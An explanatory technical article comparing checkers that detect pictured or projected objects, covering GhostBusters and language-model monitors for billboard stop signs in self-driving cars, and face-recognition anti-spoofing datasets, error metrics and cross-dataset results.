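The rate of wrongly discarded real signs is 0.04 percent in a test of about 2,500, and the true rate could be as high as 0.12 percent at 95 percent confidence. At 0.04 percent, a car that passes 500 signs a day would wrongly discard about one every five days. The uncertainty is larger if several test images show the same sign. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent real signs with none discarded.

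The team also tested GhostBusters with the seven sign detectors that had accepted most of the projections. They report that it cut the share accepted to 0.01 percent, but that would be only half of one image out of the 5,108 tested. Their other figure, an average of less than 1 percent, is easier to reconcile with the data.

The checker is fast enough to use in a car. It has about one million parameters and took 1.2 milliseconds to check each sign on a desktop graphics card. Checking 100 signs a second would use about 4 percent of that card's capacity.

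The committee also held up fairly well when the researchers attacked it with eight methods that use full knowledge of the networks. Its accuracy was, on average, more than 50 percent better than any single member's. An attacker with a projector can change a sign's brightness and colours, but has little control over how the wall behind it appears to move as the car approaches.

### What the GhostBusters test leaves open

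The test used only projections, so it provides little evidence about printed posters by day. A printed sign reflects sunlight much as a real one does, so it lacks the extra brightness that the light network learned to detect. A print on smooth vinyl also has no bricks or leaves showing through it. That leaves the context and depth networks, which together caught 72.5 percent of the projections.

Depth should still help with signs printed on billboards. The context network might reject these signs based on their surroundings, but its negative examples were random stretches of road, and few of them may have included an advertisement.

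Daylight could also cause false positives. All the real signs in the training set appeared at night, and a sign in full sun may be much brighter than any of them. The light network could therefore classify it as projected. Adding daytime footage of real signs to the training set would be a simple remedy, but it might make the light network less useful.

The nine surfaces are another limit, because the networks may have learned to recognise them instead of the projections. According to *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms*, the test set also included projections onto surfaces absent from training, which is a useful safeguard, but the application gives no separate result for them.

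The application's claims also cover pedestrians and vehicles, but the experiment tested only signs. A checker for people would need new training and might rely on different cues. People can be almost anywhere, so context would probably help less than it does for signs, while depth would often help more, especially for pedestrians in the open.

In 2024, other researchers published PhaDe and DeGhost, which also deal with detecting phantoms. *VOGUES*, by Muller, Man and colleagues, checks an object's parts instead. It uses pose estimation, which locates parts of a body or object, and compares the result with the detector's output. This can expose an attack that makes a detector report a person where there is no human shape. It probably wouldn't expose a poster of a person, since a good photograph shows the head, arms and legs in the right places.

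### Checkers that reason about the scene in words

A person who sees a stop sign pictured on a billboard knows that drivers don't have to obey it. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could supply that knowledge. They call such a scene a semantic anomaly, an unusual combination of familiar things.

One monitor examines a simulated car's camera image twice a second. OWL-ViT, a detector that accepts text queries, first lists what is in the scene, using phrases such as "near the road". The program puts this list into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model. The prompt contains four questions about each object, including whether it is common and whether it could make the car do something unsafe. One of the prompt's worked examples is a pedestrian with a green balloon, which a car might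 mistake for a traffic light, but none of the examples involves a picture of an object.

The researchers placed billboards and posters showing stop signs along 16 routes in the driving simulator CARLA. A simple driving program stopped for the pictured signs, sometimes in the middle of a junction or on a motorway. The monitor caught the mistake on 15 of the 16 routes.

That result is less impressive than it sounds because of how the researchers counted. One alert at any moment while the billboard was visible counted as a success. They counted false alarms separately for each observation, and in the same drives the monitor raised one in 14 percent of observations without a billboard in view. If a billboard stays in view for five seconds, the monitor makes ten observations. A monitor that ignored the billboard and raised alarms at random at that rate would still "catch" it with probability

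$$1 - (1-0.14)^{10} \approx 0.78$$

The false alarm rate was 9 percent on ordinary drives past real stop signs, or about one false alarm every five or six seconds. It was 46 percent on drives past ordinary traffic lights.

Most of the errors came from the scene descriptions. OWL-ViT sometimes described a real stop sign as an image on a billboard when no billboard was present. If a car used that output to discard detections, it could drive past a real stop sign. When the researchers supplied perfect descriptions from the simulator, the monitor caught all 16 pictured signs and raised false alarms in 3 to 4 percent of observations on the stop-sign drives.

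OWL-ViT therefore had to tell pictures from real objects using the camera image, and the phrase "image of a stop sign on a billboard" already contains that judgement. The language model only had to infer what the phrase meant for driving, and even this was sometimes unreliable. In one scene it classified the billboard as normal on the grounds that a self-driving car should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. Changing the order of the items in that scene's description reversed the classification.

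Elhafsi and colleagues also tried two methods that need no language model. One measures the detector's uncertainty and caught 13 percent of the billboard signs. The other measures how much an image differs from ordinary driving and caught 31 percent. Both have trouble because a billboard sign looks familiar and the detector can be confident about it. But the uncertainty measure caught 80 percent of ordinary detection mistakes, compared with 9 percent for the language model, although false alarms were frequent for both. Combining the uncertainty measure with the language model could therefore be useful.

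### Faster checks with stored experience

Large language models can answer too slowly for a moving car. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to answer with step-by-step reasoning. A car at 50 km/h travels about 260 m in that time. A GPT-3.5 model took 3.1 seconds, in which the car travels 43 m, close to the 45 m it needs for emergency braking on a slippery road.

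The check has two stages. The fast stage turns each scene description into an embedding and compares it with stored embeddings from drives that went well. In the simplest version, the comparison uses the same similarity measure as a text search of recorded drives, and a scene gets a high anomaly score when nothing in the store resembles it. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5 percent of ordinary scenes exceed it. Only scenes above the threshold go to the slow stage, where a language model decides whether the oddity is dangerous.

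With the small language model MPNet, describing a scene and computing its embedding took about 0.05 seconds on a computer made for robots. While the slow stage runs, the controller keeps several safe manoeuvres available. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, this approach always reached the chosen fallback, while a planner that started looking for a fallback only after identifying the danger reached one in 15 percent of them.

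On the driving scenes from 2023, embeddings from Mistral, a larger language model, caught 95 percent of anomalies at a 5 percent false alarm rate. MPNet caught 69 percent. Both results assume perfect scene descriptions, and Sinha and colleagues don't give separate figures for billboards. CLIP, which makes embeddings directly from images, caught 86 percent at a 5 percent false alarm rate. But when the stored images came only from routes that never passed an anomaly, its false alarm rate rose to 57 percent because it treated unfamiliar roads as anomalies.

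Fast checks of this kind don't need examples of pictured objects, but they need a broad record of ordinary driving. They can miss a stop sign on a billboard because its description may closely resemble stored descriptions of real stop signs and harmless billboards. If the car has often passed pictured signs without reacting, descriptions of those signs may also be stored, and the check will then treat them as normal.

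### What vision-language models make of pictures

A vision-language model takes the image as input, so it doesn't depend on another model's description. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-4V, an early model of this type, caught 89 percent of the anomalies with 10 percent false alarms when it reasoned step by step.

*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* reports much lower figures for the newer GPT-4o on scenes from the same collection. GPT-4o flagged 33 percent of the frames with anomalies, but only 12 percent of those with a stop sign pictured on a billboard. Its false alarm rate on the stop-sign scenes was 3 percent. A newer model is unlikely to be so much worse, so differences in prompts or scoring probably explain much of the gap.

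Scoring each frame separately makes the task look harder than in the 2023 study. A model with an independent 12 percent chance of flagging a billboard in each frame has a 72 percent chance of flagging it at least once in ten frames. Results on real frames are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the two studies' detection rates are still not comparable.

The paper's own method compares parts of each image with ordinary driving images. A network called DINOv2 divides the image into 256 patches and makes an embedding for each. In one version, a detector and a segmentation model first outline the objects, and the program averages the embeddings inside each outline. A filter then removes small suspicious areas. This version flagged 17 percent of frames with a billboard stop sign, slightly more than GPT-4o, but also 11 percent of frames without an anomaly. Without the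 outlines, the method did worse than chance on billboard stop signs, flagging 4 percent of the frames that had one and 33 percent of frames without an anomaly.

GPT-4o's low score doesn't mean it mistook the pictures for real signs, as its answer about the safety reminder showed. The prompt was about whether anything in the scene could lead to unsafe driving, but a checker should determine whether a particular detected sign is real and applies to the car. None of these studies scored the models on the checker's task.

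The test also used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and current models may do considerably better. The test images were simulated and may not look like the photographs the model was trained on.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) instead uses real images of 12 scenes linked to reported failures of automated cars. Four of the scenes contain pictures: cyclists in an advertisement on the back of a vehicle, a mountain landscape on another vehicle, stop signs printed on a truck, and an image of the road continuing on a panel placed across it. OWL-ViT describes each scene, and four language models each output a confidence that the scene is an anomaly.

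All four models gave the false road at least 85 percent. Their answers for the printed stop signs ranged from 14 to 95 percent. Three models gave the advertisement with cyclists 10 percent or less, and the fourth, a small Llama model, gave it 90 percent.

This is a weak test of whether the system can recognise pictures. Loukas and colleagues put a description of each anomaly into OWL-ViT's list of possible phrases, including one for a vehicle with an advertisement depicting cyclists. A developer can't write a description in advance for a picture nobody has thought of. The researchers also report no results on normal scenes, so a model that called everything an anomaly would have looked perfect.

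### Choosing between the two kinds of checker

The table compares results on pictured signs. The detection rates come from different tests and use different units, so they don't rank the methods.

| Checker | Time per check | Pictured signs flagged | False alarms | Pictures needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostBusters | 1.2 ms per sign | 99.4% of images of projections | None in the test, by choice of threshold | Yes, projections on nine surfaces |
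| Language model given a scene description | Seconds, for models of similar age | 94% of billboards or posters | 9–14% of observations | None |
| GPT-4o given the image | Usually seconds | 12% of frames | 3% of frames | None |
| Image embeddings with object outlines | Not reported | 17% of frames | 11% of frames | None, but needs ordinary driving images |

Of these methods, only a trained checker is both fast enough and accurate enough in tests for braking decisions, and only for depictions like those in its training set. A developer who wants it to handle prints, screens and murals has to collect examples of each.

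Checkers that need no training examples could help find examples in recorded drives. Speed matters little in that search, and reviewers can discard false alarms. A checker's usefulness depends on how much more often it flags a frame with a picture than one without. For GPT-4o the ratio was 0.12 to 0.03, so when pictured signs are rare, a flagged frame is only about four times as likely to contain one as a randomly chosen frame. For the embeddings with outlines, the ratio was about 1.5. The fleet trigger in the earlier example, which caught 80 percent of advertisements and flagged 1 percent of other images, had a ratio of 80. Asking GPT-4o a direct question, such as whether each detected sign is printed on something, would probably improve its ratio.

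## What face recognition learned from training on pictures of faces

Face recognition systems have used checkers to detect pictures of faces for more than a decade. These systems compare the face in front of the camera with a stored one, and a sharp photograph of the right person can match as well as the person does. Early systems therefore accepted printed photos and videos replayed on screens. Researchers responded by building training sets with thousands of these depictions, all labelled as fakes, and they have tested the effects of training on such examples for longer than researchers in any other field.

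### The two error rates

In ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the standard numbered 30107-3, a presentation attack is anything presented to a biometric sensor in order to interfere with the system. Presentation attack detection is the automatic recognition of such attempts. A checker can accept a fake or reject a real face, and the standard has a separate rate for each error:

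$$\text{APCER}_k = \frac{\text{fakes of kind } k \text{ accepted}}{\text{fakes of kind } k \text{ shown}} \qquad \text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{real faces rejected}}{\text{real faces shown}}$$

APCER is the attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER is the bona fide presentation classification error rate. For a checker with true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, APCER equals $1-t$ and BPCER equals $f$.

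ISO/IEC require a separate APCER for each kind of fake because an average can hide a complete failure. In their example, one system catches every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so it catches 90 percent overall. Another catches 85 percent of the fakes of each kind. The first system is worse if an attacker can find and use the tenth kind, and better otherwise.

Researchers usually pool the kinds of attack anyway and report the average of the two rates, (APCER + BPCER)/2, as the error rate. Random guessing gives an error rate of 50 percent.

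### Training sets made of depictions

Liu, Jourabloo and Liu (2018), in *Learning Deep Models for Face Anti-Spoofing*, list the early datasets along with their own, SiW. These are the main ones:

| Dataset | Year | People | Real and fake examples | Media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUAA | 2010 | 15 | 5,105 and 7,509 images | Prints |
| CASIA | 2012 | 50 | 150 and 450 videos | Prints, one type of screen |
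| Replay-Attack | 2012 | 50 | 200 and 1,000 videos | Prints, two types of screen |
| MSU-MFSD | 2015 | 35 | 110 and 330 videos | Prints, two types of screen |
| OULU-NPU | 2017 | 55 | 1,980 and 3,960 videos | Two types of print, two of screen |
| SiW | 2018 | 165 | 1,320 and 3,300 videos | Two types of print, four of screen |

Fakes outnumber real faces in all of these datasets, by five to one in Replay-Attack. As with GhostBusters, a network can't do well on them by accepting everything that looks like the object.

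The 1,000 fake videos in Replay-Attack have little variety for their number, since they all come from prints, an iPhone 3GS or an iPad. Some later collections cover many more people. UniAttackData, which *DINO-VPT* uses, has 28,706 images of 1,800 people and includes both physical and digital attacks.

### Results on the same dataset and on a new one

In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) trained four models on one dataset at a time and tested each trained version on CASIA, Replay-Attack, MSU-MFSD and OULU-NPU. Two of them, DeepPixBiS and FSFM-FAS, are specialist models trained for this task. The other two are general-purpose image networks, which the researchers left unchanged except for adding one small trainable layer.

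| Model | Error rate on the same dataset | Error rate on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPixBiS | 3.4% | 43.1% |
| FSFM-FAS | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| InternViT-6B | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 12.6% | 31.6% |

After training on Replay-Attack, DeepPixBiS had an error rate of 0.0 percent on that dataset's test images and 47 to 61 percent on the other datasets. A rate above 50 percent means it rejected a larger share of real faces than of fakes.

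Early face anti-spoofing methods did poorly on datasets they had not been trained on. *Learn Convolutional Neural Network for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Yang, Lei and Li, 2014) was apparently the first paper to apply a convolutional network to the task. Using single frames cropped to the face, the network had an error rate of 7.4 percent on CASIA and 2.1 percent on Replay-Attack when it was trained on the same dataset. When it was trained on the other dataset, the rates were 45.5 and 48.8 percent. A year earlier, hand-designed measures of texture and motion had error rates between 47 and 61 percent in the same cross-dataset tests.

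Yang and colleagues then trained the network on both datasets together, and its error rate fell to 13.3 percent on CASIA and 3.3 percent on Replay-Attack. The network's design and the test videos had not changed, so the videos must have contained cues that the network could learn to use. It had lacked training examples from the other dataset. But the result doesn't show whether the network learned one general rule or a separate rule for each dataset.

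A new medium can cause errors even within one dataset. When Liu and colleagues trained their model on three of SiW's screens and tested it on the fourth, its error rate was 0.6 percent. When they trained it on prints and tested it on screens, or the reverse, the rate averaged 8.3 percent.

*Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 14 kinds of fake, leaving one out of training each time. The model had an error rate of 0.2 percent on unseen prints and 9.2 percent on unseen screen replays. This may be because the training data still included paper masks and paper glasses when prints were left out, but nothing involving a screen when replays were left out.

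### What the models learned instead

Each dataset has its own cameras, printers, screens and rooms. If one printer gives every fake a slight colour cast, a model can detect those fakes by the cast alone, but this shortcut fails on fakes from another printer.

OULU-NPU's four tests help to separate these causes. *Leveraging Intermediate Features of Vision Transformer for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) explains that the first test changes the lighting and background, the second changes the type of print or screen, the third changes the phone camera, and the fourth changes all of them. Liu and colleagues' model had error rates of 1.6, 2.7 and 2.9 percent on the first three tests and about 10 percent on the fourth. A checker that handles each change separately can therefore do much worse when the changes occur together, as they do in a new dataset.

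Yang and colleagues examined the effect of the background by widening the crop around each face to up to 2.6 times its original size. In CASIA, the wider crops of fakes include the edges of the photographs. In Replay-Attack, the fake picture also fills the background, so the crops show no edges but may show blur and unusual reflections. The best crop size differed between the datasets. With the widest crop and single frames, the error rate on Replay-Attack after training on CASIA fell from 48.8 to 23.8 percent. With two frames at a time, it was 38.2 percent. A picture's surroundings can therefore help reveal it, as they can with a billboard, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

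Lorenz and colleagues also plotted the features that InternViT computes from faces in all four datasets, and the points clustered by dataset. The features therefore carry a lot of information about where an image came from, though a classifier trained on them may not use it.

### Depth maps and pulse signals

A label of "real" or "fake" rewards any cue that separates the two groups. Liu and colleagues point out that a network could learn to recognise the bezel of a screen, for example. They tried to prevent this by training their network to produce a depth map:

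1. For each real face, a program fits a three-dimensional face model to the image and calculates the relative depth of each part. The nearest point, such as the tip of the nose, gets 1 and the furthest gets 0.
2. The program turns this into a map of 32 by 32 values. For every fake, the map is all zeros.
3. The network learns to predict the map from the image, with a penalty for errors at each position.
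4. At test time, a map with high values counts as evidence of a real face.

The depth values come from a standard face shape rather than from measurements, and even a bent print gets a depth map of zeros. The method changes the training signal by making the network predict depth for each part of the face, based largely on the pixels around it.

They added a second signal based on light reflected from the skin. Blood flow slightly changes the skin's colour with each heartbeat, and a network can learn to estimate this pulse from video. For training, each real video had a pulse signal $p$ of 50 numbers, and each fake had zeros. The final score combined the predicted pulse $\hat p$ with the predicted depth map $\hat D$:

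$$\text{score} = \lVert \hat p \rVert^2 + 0.015\,\lVert \hat D \rVert^2$$

The researchers trained several versions on 20 people from SiW and tested them on OULU-NPU. At a false detection rate of 1 percent, the version trained with ordinary labels had a true detection rate of 8.5 percent. Training on depth maps raised this to 40.2 percent, and adding the pulse raised it to 45.8 percent. The advantage was smaller at a false detection rate of 10 percent, where the three versions had true detection rates of 71.4, 78.5 and 81 percent.

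Other researchers tried simpler targets. *Deep Learning meets Liveness Detection* (2021), a survey, describes maps that contain only ones for a real face and only zeros for a fake. DeepPixBiS trains on such maps, and its 43.1 percent error rate on new datasets shows that predicting whether each part of the face is real isn't enough by itself to detect fakes reliably. Lorenz and colleagues didn't test a model trained on depth maps, so their results don't show how much learning the face's shape helps.

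Measuring depth with a sensor doesn't remove the problem either. *Cross Modal Focal Loss for RGBD Face Anti-Spoofing* (2021) combined colour images with measured depth. It did well within each of two datasets, but worse when trained on one and tested on the other. The datasets used different kinds of depth camera, one projecting a pattern of dots and the other comparing two views, which may account for part of the drop. *FMA-Net* (2026), which also combines several types of image, reported no errors on prints left out of training, but weaker results on left-out screen replays.

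### Training on several datasets

The next repair was to train on several datasets at once and discourage the network from using differences between them. In one common method, a second classifier learns to identify the dataset that each image came from. Training then adjusts the features $F$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{fake}}(F) - \beta\, L_{\text{dataset}}(F)$$

$L_{\text{fake}}$ is the loss for telling real faces from fakes, $L_{\text{dataset}}$ is the second classifier's loss, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, training favours features that make the dataset hard to identify. A variant called single-side domain generalisation brings the real faces from all the datasets close together but lets the fakes stay varied, since a print and a screen have little in common.

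Researchers usually train a method on three of the four datasets and test it on the fourth. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for this test. A version of the single-side method from 2020 had an average error rate of 11.3 percent, and the best listed method that used only images had 6.5 percent.

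Feng and colleagues also altered the training images to make shortcuts less useful. They added print and screen patterns to some images and labelled these as fakes. They added blur and other camera noise without changing the label, so blur alone was no longer a sign of a fake. They also pasted patches of real faces into fakes and trained the network to classify each patch. Trained only on MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack, their model had an error rate of 8.3 percent on CASIA and 12.1 percent on OULU-NPU. The best earlier results in their comparison were about 15 percent on each.

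Synthetic fakes have been less effective as training data than real ones. *DINOFAS* (2026) had an average error rate of 21.4 percent on the four datasets after training only on a synthetic dataset, compared with 9.1 percent in the usual test, which uses three real datasets for training.

### Large pretrained models

Many recent checkers start from a pretrained network such as CLIP. The results from Lorenz and colleagues show that adding one trainable layer to such a network isn't enough. Yusuf and colleagues instead adapted CLIP throughout its 12 blocks. They kept each original weight matrix $W_0$ and added the product of two small trainable ones:

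$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The full matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, while $A$ and $B$ together have 12,288. With 24 such additions and a final classifier, training changes about 296,000 numbers in the finished model. This preserves most of what CLIP learned and limits the network's capacity to memorise one dataset.

They also hid 30 percent of each image and trained the network to predict the missing features. That helped only slightly. In the usual test with three training datasets, the average error rate was 3.7 percent with this step and 4.0 percent after the same amount of ordinary training.

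The oldest cross-dataset test shows how much each repair achieved. In one direction, researchers train on Replay-Attack and test on CASIA, and in the other they do the reverse. The error rates are:

| Method | Replay-Attack to CASIA | CASIA to Replay-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed measures, 2013 | 48–61% | 47–51% |
| Convolutional network, 2014 | 45.5% | 48.8% |
| Depth maps and pulse, 2018 | 28.4% | 27.6% |
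| DeepPixBiS, tested in 2026 | 61.3% | 30.7% |
| InternViT with one trained layer, 2026 | 25.3% | 21.3% |
| Adapted CLIP, 2026 | 4.6% | 13.1% |

Adapted CLIP also improved as Yusuf and colleagues added datasets. Their results can be arranged to show this for the same two test sets:

| Training datasets | Error rate on CASIA | Error rate on OULU-NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Replay-Attack or MSU-MFSD alone (average) | 8.8% | 12.9% |
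| Both | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Both, plus OULU-NPU or CASIA, whichever is not the test set | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Those three, plus CelebA-Spoof | 0.7% | 2.4% |

Each added dataset brought more examples as well as more cameras and media, so we can't separate the effects of quantity and variety from this table. The small rise in the CASIA column shows that adding a dataset doesn't always help. But going from one dataset to four cut the error rate by more than four-fifths on both test sets.

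### How much of the gap remains

These recent figures are probably optimistic, because many researchers use labelled images from the test dataset to make choices about the model. Suppose a checker gives real faces scores from 2 to 4 and fakes scores from −4 to −2, with a threshold of 0. A new camera lowers every score by 3. Real faces now score from −1 to 1, so if the scores are evenly spread, the checker rejects half of them, and its average error rate across real and fake faces is 25 percent. Moving the threshold to −3 brings the error rate back to zero, but choosing that threshold requires labelled examples from the new camera.

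Feng and colleagues set their threshold on the test data. Yusuf and colleagues used separate labelled images from the test dataset to choose which saved version of the model to use. This may help explain why their basic version of CLIP had an error rate of 4.0 percent, while FoundPAD, an earlier model that adapts CLIP in much the same way, had one of 10.6 percent.

*DIME* (2026) uses a stricter test, which chooses both the saved version of the model and the threshold using only the training datasets. Its best model, pretrained on faces, had an average error rate of 5.4 percent, while most of the general-purpose networks in the same comparison had rates of 15 to 17 percent.

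Commercial products are harder to judge because their makers rarely describe the training data. The US standards institute NIST has tested 82 software-only algorithms on ordinary images. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, the best caught most fakes, and combining several algorithms improved the results. In a test by the US Department of Homeland Security, a system from ID R&D caught every fake while rejecting no more than 3 percent of real users on the Android phones tested.

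### From faces to roads

A 3 percent rejection rate is tolerable for a phone because its owner wants to be recognised and can try again. If attempts were independent, the phone would reject its owner twice in a row less than once in 1,000 times. A pedestrian doesn't know that a car has rejected them, and the same mistake tends to recur in consecutive frames. In the earlier braking example, a checker could wrongly flag at most one real pedestrian in 10,000, which is 1/300 of the phone's rejection rate.

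The task is also harder on the road because faces are farther away. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a face 16 cm wide covers 400 pixels at 40 cm but only eight at 20 m. The models in these tests usually receive faces resized to 224 by 224 pixels, but enlarging an eight-pixel face can't restore the missing detail. A phone can also prompt its user to move closer or find better light.

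Depth maps would need changes too. Frontal faces have similar shapes, so one adjustable face model can supply the training target, but pedestrians bend, carry bags and stand behind parked cars. A developer could instead use lidar to record true depth during training, even if the finished detector had only a camera. That might help the detector reject a person on a billboard, as the retraining of Depth Anything V2 suggests, but not a picture of a stop sign, because real stop signs are also flat.

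The benefit of varied training data seems more likely to carry over to object detectors. A car maker could hold out one city and one camera model, as well as surfaces and media, and choose the threshold without using images from that city or camera. It should repeat the test when it changes the camera, because even slight changes in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, according to ISO/IEC.

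Unlike presentation attacks, ordinary advertisements aren't designed to exploit the checker's weakest point, so a car maker can weight each kind of picture by how often cars meet it and how much harm a mistake would do. For projections meant to deceive cars, the error rate on the kind of picture the checker handles worst matters more, as it does in face recognition.
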